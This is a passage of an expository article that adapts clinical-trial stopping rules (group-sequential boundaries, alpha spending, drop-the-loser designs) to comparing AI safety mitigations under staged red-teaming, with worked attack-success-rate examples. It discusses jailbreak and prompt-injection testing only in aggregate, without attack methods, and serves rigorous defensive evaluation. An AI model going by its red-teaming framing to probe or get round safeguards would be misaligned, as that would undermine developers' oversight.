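# Drop-the-loser stopping rules for comparing AI safety mitigations in staged red-teaming

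## What is being compared, and how a false declaration of safety arises

A drop-the-loser design compares several candidates with a common control over several rounds and removes a preset number of the weakest after each round. Statisticians developed it for clinical trials, where funding often covers a fixed number of patients, too few to test every promising drug to the end. AI developers can face a similar choice between several candidate mitigations, which are safeguards against harmful outputs, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous exchanges, a change to the model's training or a filter on what users may ask. They test these by red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers try to make the protected system produce the behaviour that the mitigation should prevent.

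A developer with several candidate mitigations would naturally attack them all, discard the weakest, attack the rest again, and declare the last one left safe. That declaration can be false even if every attacker was competent and all results were recorded honestly. The developer has checked the results several times and kept the best of several candidates, and both practices raise the chance of mistaking a lucky run of failed attacks for protection. Clinical trials have long had rules for both problems. No published evaluation of safety mitigations appears to have used a drop-the-loser design, so the argument for adopting one must rest on trial statistics and evidence about how red-teaming works in practice.

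Red-teaming in stages is already common. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, attacked several iterations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks (prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards). The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found in four versions of the system. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

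| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Rate per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare rates instead of counts because the effort varied so much between versions. The rates fall in the hoped-for order, but they are based on 21 vulnerabilities in all. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the last generation, and each query were a separate trial, the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably about 15% of the time (own calculation), so the counts alone do not rule out luck. Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence for the production system, including the longest minimum discovery time of the four versions,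 at 30 hours.

### What an attack success rate measures

Mitigations are usually compared by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful behaviour under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical example to explain what this rate can support. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% of those on standard care, the conclusion that the treatment is better concerns patients outside the study, whose survival the observed rates only estimate. In red-teaming, the observed rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a particular distribution of attacks, conditions for the attackers and criterion of success, and a claim that one mitigation is better is about that probability.

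The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under one-shot scoring, each attempt gets one response and one verdict. Under best-of-many scoring, an attack succeeds if any response in a batch is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. A system with a 12% success rate under one-shot scoring is therefore very different from one with a 12% rate under best-of-392 scoring.

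### The running example

A red team might compare three candidate mitigations with the current safeguard, the protection already in use. It attacks the current safeguard alongside the candidates, as the control arm, because last year's figure for that safeguard came from attackers with different tools and habits. Reusing the old figure would save effort, but a mitigation that faced weaker attackers would look better than it is.

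Testing runs for three rounds, with 206 attack attempts per round on each remaining arm and one-shot scoring. Each round is followed by a look, an analysis of all the results so far. The weakest mitigation is dropped after the first look and the next weakest after the second, so the last round compares the one remaining mitigation with the current safeguard.

| Round | Arms under attack | Attempts in the round | Running total per remaining arm |
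|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 824 | 206 |
| 2 | 3 | 618 | 412 |
| 3 | 2 | 412 | 618 |

That makes 1,854 attempts. Attacks succeed against the current safeguard 12% of the time, and the developer would consider a reduction to 7% worthwhile. All these figures come from a heart-rhythm trial designed in *A Multi-Stage Drop-the-Loser Design with Superiority Boundaries* (Greenstreet, Khan and colleagues, 2026), so the published design applies unchanged.

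A single round of this size is noisy. At a true rate of 12%, 206 attempts yield about 25 successes, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points on the rate. A mitigation with no effect would score at least five points better than the current safeguard, the full improvement the developer hopes for, in roughly 6% of first rounds (own calculation).

For each mitigation $k$, write $p_k$ for its true attack success rate and $p_0$ for that of the current safeguard. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test tries to overturn, here that the mitigation is no better than what the developer already has:

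$$H_k: p_k \ge p_0.$$

Rejecting $H_k$ when it is true is a type I error. Here it is a false declaration of safety, in which the developer declares that a mitigation meets the stated claim when it does not. The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a good mitigation, leaves the developer without a useful safeguard. Power is the probability of avoiding this second mistake. Greenstreet and colleagues set power at 90% for a demanding case, in which one candidate reaches 7% and the other two improve on the control by only one percentage point, an amount they consider uninteresting.

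With three mitigations, there are two ways to count type I errors. The pairwise error rate is the probability of a false declaration for one given mitigation, whatever happens to the others. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false declaration among all three. Greenstreet and colleagues hold the one-sided pairwise rate at 2.5% because their trial evaluates distinct treatments. They accept that family-wise control may be necessary when the arms are doses of one drug or when a regulator requires it. Three settings of the same classifier would closely resemble doses. The family-wise rate also matters to a developer that means to deploy whichever mitigation survives, because an error on any of the three can lead to the same false declaration of safety.

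### Relative and absolute claims

$H_k$ concerns a relative claim, that fewer attacks succeed under the mitigation than under the current safeguard. "Safe" usually suggests an absolute claim, that the attack success rate is below some threshold $c$. The null hypothesis for the absolute claim is $p_k \ge c$, which does not involve the current safeguard.

Suppose that after all three rounds, 74 of 618 attacks have succeeded against the current safeguard (12.0%) and 43 of 618 against the survivor (7.0%). Ignoring for now how the survivor was selected, an ordinary one-sided test of the relative claim gives a p-value of about 0.001, meaning that equal true rates would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the survivor's own rate runs from about 5.2% to 9.2% (own calculation). If the safety requirement were a rate below 5%, these results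 would support the claim that the survivor is an improvement but would be evidence against declaring it safe.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) makes the same point with a school district that tests a reading app. The estimated gain in scores is 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.58. The gain is statistically significant, but the district needs at least 0.2 to justify the cost, and the test doesn't show that the gain is that large.

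Anthropic measured how often an automated attacker could hijack a browsing model with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content the model reads. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, on samples of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. This is strong evidence that the new safeguards work better than the old ones. It doesn't establish that 1.4% is low enough, because that depends on what a successful attack can do and how many attacks the product will meet.

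A test also cannot show a relative improvement if no attacks succeed to begin with. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, in a later test of Claude Cowork, no attack succeeded against three newer models even without the additional probes and classifiers, so no further safeguard could show an improvement on that evaluation.

Scoring errors affect the two claims differently as well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate under an imperfect judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, as

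$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, true rates of 12% and 7% would appear as about 15% and 11%. The mitigation still comes out ahead, provided the judge errs equally often in both arms, but its apparent rate is four points too high. A judge that misses many real successes would push the rate the other way and could carry an unsafe mitigation under the threshold.

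The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the threat actors and the assumptions, then gather evidence and decide whether it suffices. The institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Both put the absolute question first, whereas the trial designs mostly address the relative one. A developer could test against $c$ instead, but it would have to recalculate the sample sizes, including the 206 attempts per arm.

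### Two sources of excess error

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false positive rate if the analyst runs it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. As results accumulate, the observed difference between two equally good arms rises and falls by chance. An analyst who checks often and stops at the first significant result will sometimes stop on a chance difference that would have shrunk with more data.

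Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias at a nominal 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one test wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5% of 10,000 runs. Patra and Jha simulated something closer to a red-teaming comparison, in which an analyst tests for a difference between two identical groups after every 10 participants per group, up to 1,000 per group. Over those 100 tests, 37.6% of 20,000 simulated studies produced a false positive, and 19.5% had done so by the time each group reached 100 participants. A single test at the end produced a false positive in 5.1% of studies.

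These figures are bad, but independent tests would give much higher ones, 22.6% for five looks and over 99% for a hundred. Successive looks share most of their data, so their errors overlap. In the running example, three equally spaced looks at 2.5% each, with no correction and a declaration allowed at any of them, would raise the error rate for one mitigation to a little over 5%, about double the intended rate.

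Picking the best of several candidates adds error even with a single look. If three mitigations are all exactly as good as the current safeguard and the developer tests each independently at 2.5%, the probability of at least one false declaration is

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^3 = 0.073,$$

or 7.3%. The running example does slightly better because the three comparisons share a control. When the current safeguard happens to have a bad run, all three mitigations look good together, so false declarations bunch up in the same experiments and fewer experiments contain one. With arms of equal size this brings the family-wise rate down to about 6.3% (own calculation), still two and a half times the rate for a single mitigation.

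Selection also distorts the estimate. A mitigation chosen for its good results tends to look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If all three mitigations have a true rate of 12%, the best-looking one will show about 10% on average after the first round, even though it is no better than the others. A developer who includes those 206 attempts in the final analysis also includes this bias. Uncorrected looks and selection together could raise the family-wise error rate in the example to as much as about 16%, an upper limit that ignores overlap between tests.

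### Four views on what to do about it

Some argue that developers can hold the error rate at its stated level, even while dropping the weakest mitigation after each round, if they fix in advance when to examine the results and demand stronger evidence early on. Critics reply that red-teaming seldom follows a fixed schedule. They prefer e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that control the error rate whenever testing stops. Others would use the staged rounds only to choose a mitigation, then certify it on fresh attacks. Still others doubt that attack success rates can support a declaration of safety under any stopping rule.

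Much of this disagreement is about red-teaming itself. If many of the 206 attempts are variations on one trick, they provide less evidence than 206 patients would, and every error rate above is too low. If attackers learn between rounds, the third round may measure something different from the first. The views also differ on whether a developer can commit to a schedule, and on whether it needs to show that a mitigation is better than the current safeguard or that it is good enough.

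## The view that planned boundaries can control error over repeated looks

The case for planned boundaries relies on the fact that statisticians can calculate in advance how much error repeated looks add. If three uncorrected looks roughly double the chance of a false declaration, the developer can require enough extra evidence at each look to bring the chance over all three back to 2.5%. Clinical trials have done this since the late 1970s with group-sequential tests. After each group of data arrives, the analyst compares a test statistic with a stopping boundary, the value it must reach before anyone may declare success. Software companies also have a version, and *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies the two best-known boundaries to online experiments.

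The simplest red-teaming case has one candidate mitigation and the current safeguard, with 206 attempts on each in each of three rounds.

### How the looks are related

After round $j$, each arm has faced $n_j$ attempts. Write $\hat p_{0,j}$ and $\hat p_{1,j}$ for the observed attack success rates of the current safeguard and the candidate, and $\bar p_j$ for the rate in both arms together. The test statistic is

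$$Z_j = \frac{\hat p_{0,j} - \hat p_{1,j}}{\sqrt{\bar p_j (1-\bar p_j)\, \cdot 2/n_j}}.$$

A positive value favours the candidate. If the true rates are equal, $Z_j$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and a single test at the one-sided 2.5% level is significant when $Z \ge 1.96$.

The information fraction $t_j = n_j/N$ is the share of the planned data already collected, so the three looks come at $t$ = 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If one arm falls behind, its smaller sample lowers the fraction. With 206 attempts on the current safeguard and 150 on the candidate, $t$ is about 0.28 (own calculation).

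To set boundaries for all three looks together, the analyst needs to know how strongly the looks resemble each other. University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture on clinical trials, derives this from sums. Pair each attempt on the current safeguard with one on the candidate, and let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ differences, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The statistic is then $S_n/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$. The later sum contains the earlier one plus new attempts that are independent of it, so the covariance of the two sums is just the variance of the earlier one, $n_i\sigma^2$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

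$$\operatorname{Corr}(Z_i, Z_j) = \frac{n_i\sigma^2}{\sqrt{n_i\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{n_j\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_i}{n_j}} = \sqrt{\frac{t_i}{t_j}}, \qquad i \le j.$$

In the example, the statistics at the first and second looks have a correlation of 0.71, those at the second and third 0.82, and those at the first and third 0.58. With large samples, the three statistics follow a multivariate normal distribution, usually called the canonical joint distribution (*Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards*, 2023). If the candidate is better, the correlations stay the same and the mean of $Z_j$ grows as $\theta\sqrt{t_j}$, where $\theta$ is its expected value at the final look.

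The correlation does not depend on the attack success rate. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) makes the same point in general form, since its covariance matrix depends only on the information fractions, and its numerical checks include yes-or-no outcomes. A boundary that statisticians derived for trials in heart patients therefore also works for jailbreaks if the attempts are independent of one another, but red-team attempts often are not.

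Call the three boundary values $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. A false declaration can happen at the first look, or at the second after none at the first, or at the third after none before. The boundaries must satisfy

$$P(Z_1 \ge c_1) + P(Z_1 < c_1,\, Z_2 \ge c_2) + P(Z_1 < c_1,\, Z_2 < c_2,\, Z_3 \ge c_3) = 0.025,$$

with each probability calculated as if the two arms were equally good. A computer evaluates the terms by numerical integration. But this is one equation with three unknowns, so someone must also choose the boundary's shape.

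### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming

In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look. For three equally spaced looks, that boundary is 2.289, equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.011. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{j}$, where $j$ is the look number. For three looks, this gives 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. The University of Washington lecture tabulates both sets of values.

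Multiplying $Z_j$ by $\sqrt{t_j}$ turns it back into something that behaves like a running sum, and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is flat on that scale. In red-teaming, this means the candidate needs about the same lead in blocked attacks at every look. The table shows this for an example in which the current safeguard has let through 25, 50 and 74 attacks by the first, second and third looks (own calculation).

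| Look | Successes against current safeguard | Pocock: z needed | Pocock: most successes against candidate | O'Brien-Fleming: z needed | O'Brien-Fleming: most successes against candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 206 | 2.289 | 11 | 3.471 | 6 |
| 2 | 50 of 412 | 2.289 | 30 | 2.454 | 29 |
| 3 | 74 of 618 | 2.289 | 49 | 2.004 | 52 |

Under O'Brien-Fleming the required lead is 19, 21 and then 22 attacks. Under Pocock it is 14, 20 and 25.

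Suppose, then, that in round one 25 of 206 attacks succeed against the current safeguard and 13 of 206 against the candidate. The rates are 12.1% and 6.3%, and the pooled rate is 9.2%, so

$$Z_1 = \frac{0.1214 - 0.0631}{\sqrt{0.0922 \times 0.9078 \times 2/206}} \approx 2.04.$$

An analyst who ignored the later looks would compare this statistic with 1.96 and declare the candidate better. Under either boundary, the red team continues testing. The candidate roughly halved the attack success rate, but a first round at least this favourable would occur about 2% of the time if the two safeguards were equally good, and the developer has two more looks at which to wrongly declare the candidate better.

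DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how to express the same caution as an interval. The interval is the estimated difference plus or minus the standard error times the boundary value, which replaces the usual 1.96. With the O'Brien-Fleming value, the interval for the improvement after round one is about −4 to 16 percentage points (own calculation).

If attacks continue to succeed at about the same rates, with totals of 50 and 29 after round two, z is 2.49. This passes both boundaries, so the developer can declare the candidate better after 824 attempts instead of 1,236. If the developer continues to the end and the totals are 74 and 43, z is 3.01 (own calculation).

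The same boundaries can also be used to test an absolute claim, such as that a success rate is below 10%, because the joint distribution also holds for tests of a single proportion. For example, 43 successes in 618 attempts give a z of about 2.5 against that threshold, which is enough to pass at the last look under either boundary (own calculation).

### Which boundary suits a red team

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to finish early. A candidate with a true rate of 7% would beat a current safeguard at 12% after round one about 29% of the time under Pocock, against 4% under O'Brien-Fleming (own calculation). But at the final look Pocock still requires a z-statistic of 2.289, while O'Brien-Fleming requires barely more than a test with no earlier looks. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure. In one of the lecture's examples, a trial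 needs 165 patients per arm for 90% power without interim looks. Four looks raise this to 168 with a boundary of the O'Brien-Fleming type and to 195 with one of the Pocock type. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) also finds a markedly smaller increase in sample size for O'Brien-Fleming.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries still reduce the average sample size considerably when the mitigation works. A three-look design in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* has 90% power to detect the intended effect. If that effect is real, the trial succeeds at the first look about 6% of the time, at the second 53% and at the third 31%, and on average it uses about 80% of the sample that a single fixed test would need. If there is no effect, it uses on average about 1% more than the fixed test. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential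 designs* (2026) cites a 2015 review in which about 61% of published group-sequential trials used O'Brien-Fleming or a closely related method.

Early results can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to sample size. DeMets and Lan explain that one trial chose the O'Brien-Fleming boundary partly because the first patients to enrol may not resemble the later ones. This problem is severe in red-teaming because attackers in the first round are still learning how the mitigation behaves. It took 30 hours for anyone to find a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifier system. Red-teamers who adopt this method should probably choose O'Brien-Fleming, because it makes a first-round declaration nearly impossible.

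An early declaration also comes with an estimate that is too favorable. To cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary in round one of the example, the candidate can let through at most 6 of 206 attacks, or 2.9%. A mitigation whose true rate is 7% can therefore stop the test then only if its observed rate is more than four points too low. The declaration that it beats the current safeguard would be correct, but a safety case should not use the 2.9% without adjustment.

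A cruder alternative, the Haybittle-Peto boundary, does not need the joint distribution. With three looks, it requires a p-value of at most 0.001 at each of the first two and at most 0.023 at the last. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each look, so the total stays within 2.5% however the looks are correlated, provided each look's p-value is valid. The drawback is that the z threshold drops sharply at the last look, from about 3.1 to about 2.0. A candidate could fail at the second look with a z of 3.0, do worse in the last round, and pass with a z of 2.1.

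All these boundaries are less reliable with small counts, because the normal approximation is least accurate in the extreme tail, where O'Brien-Fleming places its first test. The University of Washington lecture recommends applying the p-value version of the boundary to a test made for small samples, or using a permutation test, which reshuffles the results between arms to see how often chance gives as large a gap. For 25 and 13 successes, reshuffling gives a p-value of about 0.03 instead of the 0.02 from the formula (own calculation), so even an analyst using the unadjusted threshold would not have declared success. A mitigation that lets through only one or two attacks needs one of these tests instead of the normal approximation.

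### Spending the error

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original methods require a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but real trials don't always keep to such a schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar rather than after equal numbers of deaths. An extra meeting would also have changed the number of looks, leaving it unclear what the boundaries should be.

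Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, answered by fixing a budget instead of a schedule. An alpha-spending function $\alpha^*(t)$ states how much of the permitted error the analyst may have used by information fraction $t$. It starts at zero and reaches the full $\alpha$, here 0.025, at $t=1$. The two common choices are

$$\alpha^*_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right], \qquad \alpha^*_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha \ln\!\left[1 + (e-1)t\right],$$

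where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 2.2414 for $\alpha = 0.025$.

The O'Brien-Fleming formula comes from assuming that someone watches the running sum continuously and declares success if it touches a fixed line. Once a random path has touched the line, it is as likely to end up above it as below. The chance of having touched it by time $t$ is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time $t$, which is why the formula has a 2 in front. Lan and DeMets could not derive a formula for Pocock's boundary this way because, if someone watches continuously from the start, $Z$ is certain to cross any constant boundary by chance, however high. They chose a logarithmic formula instead because it is simple and gives boundaries similar to Pocock's in practice.

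| Information fraction $t$ | Cumulative error, O'Brien-Fleming type | Cumulative error, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0001 | 0.0113 |
| 2/3 | 0.0060 | 0.0191 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

The Pocock type uses almost half the budget on the first look. The analyst calculates the boundaries from the budget one look at a time, in order. The first boundary satisfies $P(Z_1 \ge c_1) = \alpha^*(t_1)$, the second satisfies $P(Z_1 < c_1, Z_2 \ge c_2) = \alpha^*(t_2) - \alpha^*(t_1)$, and so on. Each boundary depends on past and present looks but not on how many will follow.

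For three equal rounds, the Pocock-type spending function gives boundaries between 2.28 and 2.30, almost the same as the original. The O'Brien-Fleming type gives about 3.71, 2.51 and 1.99 (own calculation), which match the original less closely, as the software manual *Spending functions* also warns. The z of 2.49 after round two exceeds the original O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.454 but falls just short of the spending version's 2.51, so a developer has to name the version in the plan.

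Now suppose the red team gets less access than it expected and completes 179 attempts per arm by the first look and 340 by the second, or 29% and 55% of the planned total. The University of Washington lecture works through these same fractions. The O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries become 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The first two are higher than planned because those looks come after fewer attempts, and the overall error rate remains 2.5%.

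*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that this flexibility requires the amounts of information at the looks to be independent of the observed effects. A holiday or a late delivery of API credits can therefore change the timing of a look without causing a problem. But if the analyst calls a look because the last forty attacks on the candidate have failed, the analyst has selected the statistic for being high, and it no longer follows the distribution used to set the boundary.

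DeMets and Lan report that with the common smooth spending functions, even more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error rate. They also cite a worst-case analysis in which someone deliberately abusing the method could double the error rate. These results are fairly reassuring when an eager analyst uses an ordinary spending function, but less so when a developer has a launch deadline and can choose any function.

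Regulators take a similar view. Under the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, sponsors should specify before the trial how many looks they will take and when, and justify their stopping rules. They may use methods that let the timing shift slightly to fit a monitoring committee's schedule.

### Group-sequential tests of AI models

IBM researchers have used planned boundaries to evaluate AI models, though not safety mitigations. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock boundaries to evaluations of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started each evaluation with 600 benchmark questions, added 100 at a time, and recalculated the result after each batch with gsDesign, a software package from clinical research.

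Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points either way cut the cost by 80%, and stopping when further questions added little precision cut it by 44%. When two models differed by more than two points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When the gap was under 1.2 points, the comparison typically used the whole benchmark without reaching significance.

One of their tests closely resembles a deployment decision. A new model had to beat the current one by at least two points with 95% confidence, and testing also stopped if such an improvement became unlikely. On average this took 63% of the questions. They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. A fixed sample of about 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method separated 76%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the sequential method could continue to the full 14,400 questions when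 necessary, but it does show the advantage of asking more questions when two models are close.

Arviv and colleagues assume that the observations are independent, that the test statistic is approximately normal, and that the number of looks is fixed in advance. These assumptions are easy to satisfy on a benchmark, because the questions exist before the test begins and no question gets harder because a model answered the last one well. They are harder to satisfy in red-teaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that open-ended red-teaming changes the test distribution as attackers find new attacks, and that the attempt budget and stopping rule determine whether a result measures success per attempt, cumulative success or time to first success. A red team that abandons each line of attack as soon as it works does not collect the 206 one-shot attempts that the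 formula for $Z_j$ assumes.

A stopping rule can greatly cut the number of trials without controlling how often a developer declares success by mistake. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Across nine validation settings, it removed 57% to 97% of planned trials and left the overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full run. It also samples more cautiously when success is rare, which is useful for attacks that seldom work. But the tool aims for a precise estimate, so a developer who also wants to limit mistaken declarations of success has to do so separately, for example with a group-sequential boundary.

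### Whether a user can stop for any reason

Arviv and colleagues say that users may in principle stop "for any reason" without losing the statistical guarantees. That would be convenient for a red team, but it is true of only some kinds of stopping.

Suppose the developer stops and declares nothing because the red team runs out of money after round two, or because an attacker finds a flaw so bad that nobody wants to continue. This can lower the error rate but not raise it, because a false declaration requires the statistic to cross the boundary at a planned look, and cancelling the remaining looks only removes opportunities for that. The FDA draft relies on the same logic when it recommends non-binding futility rules, which are guidelines for giving up on a treatment that seems unlikely to succeed. The sponsor can ignore them and continue without raising the type I error, as long as it calculated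 the success boundaries without counting on those stops. But the developer can't stop early for outside reasons and still claim success. DeMets and Lan say that when a trial ends before reaching a boundary, significance obviously "cannot be claimed."

Extra looks for success, however, can raise the error rate. Suppose a developer plans three looks with Pocock's threshold of 2.289, but then checks ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the statistic passes that threshold. The correct Pocock threshold for ten looks is 2.555. According to the University of Washington's tables, a constant threshold of 2.270 over ten looks corresponds to a 5% error rate, so 2.289 gives just under 5%, almost twice what the developer reports. A spending function would have accommodated all ten looks, but only with a higher threshold at each. The remark by Arviv and colleagues is therefore safe to rely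 on only if the developer declares success at planned looks, using the adjusted thresholds, as their third assumption already requires.

Running past the planned end also breaks the guarantee. If the final z is 1.9 and the developer orders another 200 attempts per arm, the planned tests have already used the whole 2.5% allowance for type I error, and any new test adds to the error. The FDA draft warns that changing the sample size in response to the observed effect can more than double the type I error if the analysis ignores the change. Teams will most want a few more attacks after a near miss, so a developer who may want them should write the extension into the plan, along with a method of analysis that allows for it.

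Arviv and colleagues also do not correct for the number of models they compare, a simplification they acknowledge. In 1,000 comparisons of equally good models at the 5% level, about 50 would show a false difference (own calculation), even if each used the right sequential boundary. A developer with three candidate mitigations has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries control only the error rate of each pairwise comparison.

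## Dropping the weakest mitigation after each round

In the running example, a developer could compare three candidate mitigations separately, each with its own attacks on the current safeguard, using 3,384 attempts in total. Greenstreet and colleagues calculate that sharing one control arm reduces the total to 2,276, and that also dropping the weakest candidate after each round reduces it to about 1,850. However, the candidate in the last round was kept because it did well earlier, so a boundary meant for a candidate named in advance may be too lenient for it.

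### From two stages to several

The earliest designs of this kind had two stages. Wason, Stallard and colleagues (2014), in *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials*, trace them to Thall, Simon and Ellenberg, who proposed in 1989 that a trial should test several treatments against a control and continue with the best one only if it looked effective enough. Sampson and Sill's 2005 version always continues with the best treatment. In 2008, Stallard and Friede allowed more than two stages, but they set their boundaries as if the leading treatment had the best results at every stage. This is usually not the case, so the boundaries are stricter than necessary.

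Wason and colleagues worked out the exact calculation for any number of stages. They describe a design by the number of candidates in each stage, so the running example is a 3:2:1 design. The developer fixes those numbers before the first attack. Extra stages help most when there are many candidates. In one of their examples with eight treatments, a trial with no interim look needs 864 patients, a two-stage design 715 and an 8:3:1 design 585. With three treatments the totals are 312, 282 and 270, and they think a third stage is probably worth the administrative work only with four or more. Adding a stage takes less work for a red team than for a hospital, but a developer with only three candidates shouldn't expect much from it.

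### Allowing for how the survivor was chosen

In the design by Wason and colleagues, the red team drops the lowest-ranked mitigation after each round. It tests for success only once, at the end, by comparing the remaining mitigation's test statistic with a critical value $c$.

Suppose none of the three mitigations is better than the current safeguard. A mitigation named in advance would have an average final z of 0, but the survivor's average is about 0.46 (own calculation) because two rounds of selection have favoured arms that scored well by chance. The critical value has to be high enough to offset this bias.

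To find it, Wason and colleagues use the fact that if all the mitigations are equally good, every order of elimination is equally likely. Three mitigations can finish in six orders, so it is enough to calculate the probability of one order together with a false declaration, and multiply by six:

$$6 \cdot P\big(\text{3 drops out first, then 2, and } Z_{1,3} \ge c\big) = \alpha.$$

Here $Z_{k,j}$ is the statistic for mitigation $k$ at look $j$. "Mitigation 3 drops out first" means that $Z_{1,1} - Z_{3,1}$ and $Z_{2,1} - Z_{3,1}$ are both positive, and "then 2" means that $Z_{1,2} - Z_{2,2}$ is positive. These differences and the final statistic together follow a multivariate normal distribution, so a computer can evaluate the probability directly.

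For a family-wise error rate of 2.5%, $c$ is about 2.30, compared with 1.96 for a single test (own calculation). If 74 of 618 attacks succeed against the current safeguard, the survivor can let through at most 49 to pass, instead of the 53 allowed under the single-test threshold.

This calculation assumes that no mitigation works. Wason and colleagues prove that the error rate can't be higher when some work and others don't. They compare an imagined trial in which every candidate is exactly as good as the control with one in which some are better and the rest are equal or worse. They give the control the same results in both trials, and pair each ineffective candidate in the second trial with a candidate in the first that has the same random variation. The first trial's candidate then always does at least as well against the control as its partner does.

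If the first trial drops one of these partners, another remaining candidate can replace it. The dropped candidate had the lowest score, so the replacement's score is at least as high. So whenever an ineffective candidate survives the second trial and passes $c$, the survivor of the first trial passes too. False declarations are therefore at least as common in the first trial, where $c$ already limits them to 2.5%. Statisticians call this strong control, and *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* ranks it among the strictest standards for a multi-arm trial.

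### Adding early stopping

Under this scheme the red team makes every planned attempt, even when one mitigation is clearly better by the second look. Greenstreet and colleagues add a way to finish sooner. Their procedure, applied to the running example, is:

1. Attack the current safeguard and every remaining mitigation 206 times each.
2. Calculate each mitigation's statistic from all its results so far, and drop the mitigation with the lowest.
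3. Compare every mitigation still left with the boundary for that look, which is 3.47 at the first look and 2.45 at the second. If all of them pass, stop and recommend the one with the highest statistic. Otherwise run another round.
4. After the third round, compare the one survivor with 2.00, and declare it better than the current safeguard only if it passes.

Suppose that in round one 25 attacks succeed against the current safeguard and 13, 18 and 22 succeed against mitigations A, B and C. The mitigations' test statistics are about 2.04, 1.13 and 0.47. The red team drops C, which has the lowest. Neither A nor B reaches the round-one threshold of 3.47, so testing continues. After round two the totals are 50 for the current safeguard, 29 for A and 38 for B. The red team drops B, and A's statistic of 2.49 passes the round-two threshold of 2.45. The developer can declare A better than the current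 safeguard after 1,442 attempts, 412 fewer than planned.

One outstanding mitigation can't end the test at the first look, because the other remaining mitigation must also pass 3.47. After the second look only one mitigation remains, so the condition applies only to that one.

The plan also needs a rule for ties, which the normal approximation does not account for. Two mitigations with true attack success rates of 12% would let through the same number of attacks in round one about 6% of the time (own calculation). Without a rule, someone who knows the results and may have a favourite would have to choose which one to drop.

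### Why dropping arms cannot raise the pairwise error rate

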